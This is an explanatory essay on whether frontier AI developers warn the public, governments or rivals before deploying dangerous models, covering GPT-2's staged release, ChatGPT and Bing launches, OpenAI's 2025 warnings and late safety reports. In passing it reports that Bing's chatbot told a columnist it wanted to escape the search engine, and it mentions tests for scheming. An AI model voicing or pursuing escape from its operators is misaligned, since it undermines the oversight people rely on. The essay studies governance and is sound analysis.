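# Whether AI Developers Would Give Advance Warning Before Deploying a Dangerous System

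## What a warning window is and what it would be for

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their models write software, help with scientific research and find security flaws. The companies test new models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. A developer that found such an ability could tell outsiders about it some days before letting anyone use the model. Whether it would, and how many days ahead, matters to anyone who would have to prepare.

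A *warning window* is the time between a developer's announcement that it will deploy a potentially dangerous system on a stated date and the deployment itself. If a company announces on 1 March that it will open a model with strong hacking abilities to all customers on 31 March, and keeps it closed until then, the warning window is 30 days. Without a date, a hospital's IT department cannot tell whether to start on security jobs that take three days or ones that take three months. If the company releases the model earlier than announced, the department will not have finished the work it planned.

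Other kinds of warning are easy to mistake for this one. Executives of AI companies often say that AI could be catastrophic, but they don't specify a model or a date, so nobody has a reason to act that week. Safety reports are much more specific. The usual one is the system card (some companies call it a model card), in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", so someone who learns of a danger that way gets zero days' notice before the model becomes available.

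A *warning shot* is a smaller disaster, or a near miss, that alerts people to the possibility of a larger one. It is unplanned and comes from a system that is already running. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want frontier AI development halted, doubt that warning shots would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a survivable disaster would almost have to come from a much less capable system than the one they fear, so people might well draw the wrong lesson from it. They also argue that COVID was an obvious occasion to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, yet that research went on largely unrestricted. Some of this doubt also applies to warning windows, since notice is only useful to people prepared to act on it.

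### When deployment begins

A model usually reaches its users in stages. In *internal deployment*, the developer's own staff and automated systems use the model before outsiders have access. In a *limited release*, selected outside organisations get access. In a *general release*, any customer can use the model, or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A notice "before deployment" could come before any of these stages.

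Outsiders rarely hear about the internal stage while it is happening. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research in sealed-off computing environments, then internal deployment, then external deployment, with a safety review before each move. The reviewers it mentions are the company's own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

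Even tests called "pre-deployment" can come after broad internal deployment. In *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies whether outside safety tests had come before or after that stage. One answer was that all the outside tests on hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) had come before. Another was that the outside tests had finished afterwards. So a company's staff can be using a model widely while the company still describes it as not yet deployed. A warning at that point is already too late for some dangers, because a thief can steal the weights, or the model can misbehave on the company's own network, before any customer has access.

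A limited release gives the chosen organisations a head start on everyone else. The best-known recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their software. One model can also be at two stages of release at once. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that when OpenAI prepared a broad release of its Astra model in September 2026, it reserved the model's full hacking ability for a limited group of testers.

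Publishing a model's weights is the one step a developer cannot take back. The developer can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, according to a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. A warning window before publication is therefore the last chance to change the outcome as well as to prepare for it.

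### How a company decides to release a model

Most large developers now work from a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that sets out which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The Carnegie primer calls the underlying idea an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment until they are. The level of ability that triggers the stronger safeguards is called a *capability threshold*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies had conditions for halting a deployment.

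OpenAI's procedure is fairly typical. Staff test the model and write a capabilities report on whether it has crossed a threshold. A second report covers the safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and recommends approval, more tests or stronger protection, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model is *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development, regardless of any plans to release it.

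Tests often fail to establish whether a model is dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could neither confirm nor rule out that the models had reached the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered what the company calls an "early warning alert" for chemical and biological risk. That alert is a step in Google's own procedure, not a notice to the outside world. A developer giving an honest warning would often have to say that its model may be dangerous but that it cannot yet tell.

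Nothing in this procedure requires a date. The condition for release is that the safeguards are good enough, so a developer can release a system the day after it reaches that conclusion. Advance notice of a release is not among the nine common elements METR identified in the policies. Some policies mention telling governments about a danger, but only in loose terms. Google DeepMind's says the company will "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy half marks for information sharing, on the grounds that words like "may" and "aim to" are too vague.

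The frameworks also change often, so a promise of notice that appeared only in one of them could disappear in the next revision. In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports, which periodically assess the overall risk from its models. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it, which is weaker than a promise to pause. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was the fifth of that year. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI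 Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Who could use the notice, and for what

The value of a window depends on who hears about it and how long they have. For a model with dangerous hacking abilities, a rough estimate looks like this:

| | One week | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Install pending updates, change weak passwords | Press companies and politicians for answers | Organise campaigns, bring lawsuits |
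| Governments | Demand the test results, put emergency teams on alert | Test the model, issue advice to industry | Agree a response with other countries, draft emergency rules |
| Operators of critical systems (hospitals, banks, power grids) | Install patches that already exist, add staff to monitoring | Search their own software for flaws and fix the worst | Replace some old equipment, rehearse working without it |
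| Rival developers | Check their own models for the same ability | Strengthen existing safeguards, share information on attacks | Build new safeguards, or rush out a competing model |

A week's warning mostly helps organisations that already have a plan. A month is long enough for someone outside the company to check whether the warning is accurate, and the US government's early access scheme also uses 30 days. However long the warning, members of the public can do the least for themselves, though they can push others to act.

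The estimate would be more pessimistic for biology. A software company can fix a flaw in days once it knows where to look, but a month's notice of a model that could help someone make a new pathogen is not long enough to develop a vaccine. In that case, the main use of a warning window would be to persuade or compel the developer not to deploy the model.

Governments have the strongest claim to early notice because only they could compel a developer to change its plans. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments need to know about dangerous models before they are released or developed further. It warns that if governments cannot see into the companies, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss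 important abilities and that test scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. A government could therefore have a month's notice and still not know whether to step in.

Warning rivals is the most doubtful case, because they are best placed to understand the danger but also have a commercial reason to respond by speeding up. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

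### What experts thought in 2023

The question of whom to tell has come up before. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI ran between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements about good practice. They received 51 responses, about half of them from people who worked at AI companies. Respondents could skip some of the statements.

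They agreed with nearly everything. On the average statement 85.2% agreed somewhat or strongly, and 98% did so on assessing risks before deployment. Notifying other people came near the bottom:

- 72.5% of 51 respondents agreed that companies should notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models.
- 55.6% of 36 agreed that companies should notify parties whom a model will negatively affect. Another 22.2% answered that they did not know.
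- 42.1% of 38 agreed that companies should notify other AI companies. This had the lowest average rating of all 50 statements, and it was the only one without majority support.

People at the AI companies were less supportive of notifying governments than the academics were, with average ratings of 0.5 and 1.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not ask for reasons. They suspected that some respondents thought notifying rivals was unworkable. They also suggested that companies might already be notifying each other, since OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day. This is weak evidence, and they acknowledged that the timing could be a coincidence.

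None of the three statements gave a length of time or mentioned waiting, so a company could have complied with all of them by sending some emails the night before. None of the 50 statements covered notifying the general public. Schuett and colleagues thought that the abstract wording had raised agreement across the whole list. The survey shows that in 2023 most of these experts favoured telling governments something beforehand, but not whether they would have supported a warning window.

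### Four questions to ask of each case

Any release, pause or law can be compared with the definition by asking:

1. **Whom did the developer tell?** A public post, a private briefing for officials and early access for forty companies reach very different people.
2. **How long before deployment?** The answer depends on the stage, so the count has to run to a named one: internal deployment, limited release or general release.
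3. **How specific was the notice?** A useful one identifies the model, the kind of harm and the date.
4. **Did the deployment wait?** This means waiting out a period that the developer had announced. A model that comes out late because it was not finished does not count.

OpenAI's Astra is a case that does well on some of these and fails on others. On 7 August 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's announcement that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the unreleased model. OpenAI had paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment, according to *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed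 that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Fried reported the same day that a broad release was "coming soon". Astra was out by 4 September, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

The warning about Astra was public and named both the model and the danger. It came up to four weeks before general release, but a hospital that read the news on 7 August could not have known it had four weeks, and one that waited for the confirmation on 1 September had three days at most. Astra had no warning window, because OpenAI tied the release to safeguards and outside tests and did not announce a set waiting period.

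## GPT-2, ChatGPT and Bing: early releases from 2019 to 2023

Seven years before Astra, OpenAI held back GPT-2, a much weaker model, because people might misuse it. GPT-2 could write a page of plausible English on many subjects, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. Nobody would call it dangerous now, but the episode is still useful because OpenAI announced a risk, took nearly nine months to publish the full model, and publicly documented what it did during that time.

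### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure this was the right decision and that some researchers could build their own copy. The only date it gave was for discussing the strategy publicly again, in six months.

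OpenAI called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software's maker about a flaw first and publishing the details once the maker has had time to fix it. The analogy is loose, since nobody could issue a patch against fake text. In May OpenAI settled on a *staged release*, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects in between.

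| Date (2019) | Largest version open to everyone | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the full model |
| May | 355 million | Gave the two larger versions to selected partners and published about 250,000 sample texts from each size |
| 20 August | 774 million | Said it planned to release the full model "in a few months" |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the full weights and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

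The model sizes used here are OpenAI's later figures. Its early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The August date comes from OpenAI's six-month follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019), and the November date from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people found its writing credible. In one group, 72% judged its fake news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Cornell also asked people to score the credibility of text from different sizes of the model out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small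 final increase as a reason to release the full model. That was sensible, but it also means that much of the reason for caution was already gone by August, when the 774-million version came out.

To study deliberate misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism further trained GPT-2 models on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and showed that these models could produce propaganda for each ideology. Other partners, at the universities of Oregon and Texas, studied bias and how to detect the model's output.

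Detecting generated text was the closest thing to a defence, but no good detector emerged in the nine months. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful. The one it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company said was too low for the detector to be used alone.

### The copies

OpenAI could control only its own model, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations awkward because they touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that Connor Leahy, who built a copy, planned to publish it but withheld it to support the idea of careful release.

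Later in August, however, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched GPT-2 fairly closely on most of the standard text-prediction tests they tried. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that the students had no previous experience in language modelling and that the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students reasoned that if they could do it, many others could too. They had also tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, without success.

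For about the last ten weeks of OpenAI's wait, anyone could download a model of that size. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway. By November other developers had published even larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the process to give developers of future, more powerful models a complete test case. A company can announce a waiting period and keep to it exactly, but this protects nobody if a rival or a pair of students can publish an equivalent model sooner.

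### How the criticism held up

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get press coverage. Some people proposed renaming the company "ClosedAI". Machine learning had a strong tradition of publishing everything so that others could check it and build on it, and OpenAI had broken with that tradition because of a harm that nobody had yet seen.

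The critics were right about the danger of this particular model. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that training a model as good as GPT-2 by then cost about $20, and far larger models were free to download. Willison linked to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the people behind the original announcement. Clark compared the decision to a trade in the financial markets, where someone can be right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

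A company that warns early will sometimes warn about a model that turns out to be harmless, and people will remember the false alarm. This is a problem for anyone who wants companies to give warnings. The Next Web mocked OpenAI in a headline on the day the full GPT-2 model came out, and people brought up GPT-2 again in 2026 as a comparison when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview.

The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to judge. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers had dismissed the decision as a stunt. OpenAI did get attention, but it also organised months of outside research that a stunt would not have needed, and it published its reasons, along with samples of the model's writing, so that others could dispute them. Crootof, a law professor, acknowledged that a company might exaggerate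 a danger for its own benefit, but pointed out that it can still be open about its reasons for withholding something. Outsiders can then criticise those reasons if they are silly.

Gokaslan and colleagues objected on more practical grounds. Language models were then the best tool for detecting text written by language models, so withholding GPT-2 also kept it from people working on defences. The sample texts OpenAI released in May helped, but they were no substitute for the model itself. OpenAI eventually came closer to their view, giving easier detection as a reason for publishing the weights.

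OpenAI said in its defence that it was rehearsing for later systems that would matter more. Other developers followed its example for a few months. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, because models of that size were already public, it said. But *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that there was still no standard time frame for staged releases, although serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. It also gave an example of a staged release that failed. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later.

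OpenAI had chosen which partners got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should make that choice, partly because outside testers might fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

GPT-2 does fairly well on the four questions. OpenAI told the public 264 days before general release of the full model, named the model and the kinds of harm, and did wait. But it never gave a release date. In February it had not even promised a release, and its August plan of "a few months", which turned out to be 11 weeks, left room to change course if a partner found a problem or people misused the 774-million-parameter version. A newspaper or a spam-filter company had plenty of time to prepare but could not have known how much. By the strict definition this was not a warning window, though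 it came closer than Astra did in 2026.

### ChatGPT and the OpenAI board

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when a nonprofit board controlled the company and had the power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him a year later, but he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She gave this as one example of a habit of withholding information from the board, and denied that a frightening technical advance had prompted the dismissal.

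Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, gave much the same account when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Neither woman is a neutral witness. Toner lost her seat after the failed attempt to remove Altman, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But they come from different camps, and both say the release went ahead without communication with the board.

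OpenAI's response does little to settle who knew about ChatGPT. When PYMNTS, a business news site, asked about Toner's interview, the company pointed to a statement it had already issued. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, reported that when Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations of dishonesty to Altman in court, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle the question either.

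There may be an innocent explanation. Bloomberg described the launch as relatively quiet, and the staff may not have thought of it as a decision for the board. Still, by Toner's account, the directors learned of the general release only when the public did, so they had no specific warning to act on and there was no waiting period beforehand.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was building a chatbot into its search engine Bing at around the same time. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, that the board was supposed to review powerful models before their first release, and that it had reviewed GPT-4.

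Microsoft did not mention that some members of the public had used GPT-4 before the review. The best evidence for this is testimony at the same 2026 trial from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee. She said that Microsoft had put a version of the model into Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because she thought the company needed to set good precedents while the stakes were still low.

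*The New Yorker* published a longer version in April 2026, which the Indian newspaper Madhyamam summarised. In this version, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. It is unclear how many people at OpenAI knew. If the company advised against the test, somebody there must have known of the plan, yet Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership when the test went ahead.

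Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the company's tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. In February 2023, it had told Semafor only that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That same month, Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the same misbehaving chatbot months earlier, but it isn't certain that they were talking to GPT-4.

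The answers to the four questions are worse here than for ChatGPT. The model was well past internal deployment because ordinary people were using it, and neither they nor the safety board had advance notice. Microsoft announced no date, and the model was deployed before the companies' own review was complete.

### Notice has to work inside a company first

Before a company can warn outsiders of a release, someone inside it has to know what will be released and when, and be able to hold it until the announced date. OpenAI's board had the authority to delay a release in 2022 but, if Toner and Zilis are right, it lacked the information. In India, Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could release it to users regardless of OpenAI's advice. To cover Bing, a promise of 30 days' notice would have had to bind every partner with access to the model, not just OpenAI.

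Senior staff can also be misinformed. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a different model to skip the safety board. She said this was not true, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. An executive who believed him could have sincerely told the public that the model needed no further review.

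These cases don't prove that OpenAI or Microsoft would have kept quiet about a model they believed to be dangerous. A company might forget to tell its board about a modest product launch and still be careful with a serious threat. But a company learns whether a model is dangerous partly through the kind of reviews that people skipped in these cases.

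## Releases in 2025 with and without a warning

By 2025 OpenAI was warning the public about dangerous abilities before any of its models clearly had them. It published a warning about biology in June and one about hacking in December, and within two months of each it released a model that it treated as dangerous in that area. During the same year Google, xAI and OpenAI released other models without a safety report. People had to wait until after the release to learn about the risks of those models, and OpenAI never planned a report for one of its own.

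### OpenAI's warnings about biology and hacking

OpenAI published its biology warning on 18 June 2025, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High, the lower of the two danger thresholds in its framework. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI put its existing models, such as o3, below that level.

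OpenAI said it was preparing by training models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions, running monitors that block suspicious answers, and working with experts who tried to get around both. It planned a July summit on biodefence for selected government researchers and nonprofits, and it suggested work for others, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But it named no model and gave no date. In a footnote it repeated its framework's promise to hold back a High model until the safeguards were adequate, but outsiders could not tell from this how long they had to prepare.

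On 17 July, 29 days after the warning, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August OpenAI made the same decision about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5.

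Journalists made the June warning sound more definite than it was. Axios' headline, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), used the word "imminent", which OpenAI had avoided, though a month later it looked about right. Axios also noted that Anthropic had announced new precautions against biological and nuclear misuse when it released Claude 4 in May. Those precautions may have been just as good as OpenAI's, but the public heard about them only when Claude 4 was released.

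The hacking warning followed on 10 December, in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI defined a High model there as one that can write working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or that can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies and industrial sites. To show how fast models were improving, OpenAI gave scores from "capture the flag" exercises, where the participant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

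The prediction was weaker than the one in June. OpenAI said only that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High, not that it expected the next models to do so. It again did not specify a model, a date or the length of any wait, and it did not repeat the promise to hold a model back. It said that it would soon offer security workers special access to stronger capabilities, and that some of them were already trying out Aardvark, its tool for finding and fixing software flaws.

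GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, came out on 5 February 2026, 57 days after the warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of hacking ability: capture the flag, finding and exploiting flaws in real web applications, and attacking a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was High, but it did not regard the results as proof, because even the simulated network lacked the monitoring and defences of a well-protected target. Sam Altman was more definite in a post on X, quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

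### Does a warning about future models count?

Both warnings described a class of models that OpenAI expected to arrive at some point. Neither announced a specific deployment, so neither was advance notice in the strict sense. A company that makes synthetic DNA could still tighten its screening in June 2025 without knowing which chatbot was coming, and a bank could hire more security staff in December. For slow work like this, a vague warning several months ahead may be more useful than an exact one a week ahead. OpenAI's expectations also came true quickly, although the company was judging its own forecasts and in both cases classed the model as High only as a precaution.

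A vague warning is much less useful to someone with a deadline. Suppose a hospital needed six weeks to replace an old system that attackers could break into. It would have had enough time after OpenAI's hacking warning, but if OpenAI had released the model as quickly as it did after its biology warning, the model would have been out two weeks before the hospital finished. Readers could not tell from the two posts which release would follow its warning sooner.

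It is also unclear when the count should start. OpenAI had already written in its November system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold for hacking "in the near future", so the notice was arguably longer than 57 days. A warning about a class of models also never expires. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology as well as hacking. Counting from the biology post of June 2025, the public had 232 days' notice of that danger, but nobody spent that long preparing for GPT-5.3-Codex.

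OpenAI probably could not have named the model in December. The previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, missed the High level because its hacking was not consistent enough. Yet GPT-5.3-Codex only matched it at capture the flag, and the two scored 90% and 87% on the web applications. With differences that small, forecasting which release would reach the High level would have been little better than guessing.

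OpenAI reviews its test results before a launch, so it knew which model it would treat as High before releasing it, and it could have announced a date then. It could also have promised in the original warning to release no High model for at least 30 days, without knowing which model would cross the threshold. That promise would have delayed ChatGPT agent by one day and GPT-5.3-Codex not at all. OpenAI could not have known in advance that the promise would cause so little delay, which may be one reason it didn't make it.

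### Models released before their reports

When a company publishes a system card on the day it releases a system, people can at least learn about the system's capabilities and risks that day. In 2025, some companies released systems without doing this.

| Model | Release | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | Later, after the launch | 22 days |
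| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No report |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025 | At least 29 days |

The dates for Gemini come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. TIME also counted 22 days, and its reporting is the source of the figures for Deep Research and Grok 4.

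Google had promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its rivals "by meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". Doshi said the company wanted to try the model out in a limited way, collect feedback and publish the card with the finished product, and that it had already done the safety tests. But a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, because it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

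The card was only a few pages long. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had broken its commitments. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but no dangerous ones, so the delay probably did no harm. If the results had been worse, people outside the company would have learned of them only after more than a month of public use.

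Google eventually told TIME that it had not shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, until after its release on 25 March. Google had avoided the question when journalists asked in April.

On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of a breach of trust in an open letter that PauseAI published. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was keeping all its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks.

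Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three promises that seemed to apply. At the White House in 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on major new models more powerful than anything then available. It made similar pledges under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the Seoul pledge to assess risks before deployment, since Google said it had run its own tests first. But it saw an outright violation of the Seoul pledge to explain how governments take part in the testing. Neither of these Seoul pledges sets a publication date, which let Google publish late and still insist it had kept its word.

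The definition of deployment that the parliamentarians requested would matter just as much for a warning window. A promise of 30 days' notice before deployment would mean little if the company could call a release to hundreds of millions of people an experiment.

GPT-4.1 raises a similar problem about the word "frontier". OpenAI released it on 14 April, at first only to software developers, according to Willison's *GPT-4.1* (2025). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (reproduced in AllSides, 2025), and OpenAI saw no need for a system card. According to Nolan, the company reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. That argument is sensible to a point, because a weaker model is unlikely to bring a new danger if the company has tested its strongest models thoroughly. But GPT-4.1 beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 at coding, and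 OpenAI decided for itself that this did not make it a frontier model. A promise of advance notice for "frontier models" would likewise let the company decide which models the promise covered.

Grok 4 is the most worrying of these cases. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it in July and had still not published a safety report on 29 August, at least 29 days later, according to TIME. It published a model card after that. xAI's draft safety framework, from February 2025, included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August, left them out. Grok 4, released between the two versions, scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, according to a footnote in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. By the draft's standard, xAI had released a model with dangerous capabilities without a public account of them.

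OpenAI's record looks better in 2026. It published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of release, and did the same in August for a ChatGPT update whose models it treated as High in both hacking and biology. Two on-time reports from one company are too few to show that late reporting has ended, there or elsewhere. California can now fine large developers that violate their own published frameworks, so a missing report may cost them more than it did in 2025.

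### How well companies keep voluntary promises

These disputes concern a handful of models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the White House. Seven companies had signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or pays outsiders who find flaws. They searched for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered the 30 questions for each company, giving 480 pairs of answers. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

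The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. A zero here means only that the researchers found no public evidence of action, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was generous in other ways, because companies got credit for a constructive step even if they had also done something that worked against the commitment.

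The results on information sharing are the most relevant to advance warning. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities are what companies sell. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nine companies got credit for sharing information with other companies.

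None of the 30 questions covers notice before a release, because the companies had never promised any. The study therefore doesn't show whether they would keep such a promise, but it suggests that the wording would matter a lot. The researchers complained that many of the commitments were too vague to judge, and recommended that future ones specify what would count as keeping them. A promise of 30 days' notice would easily meet that standard if it defined deployment, because anyone could compare the date of the notice with the date of deployment.

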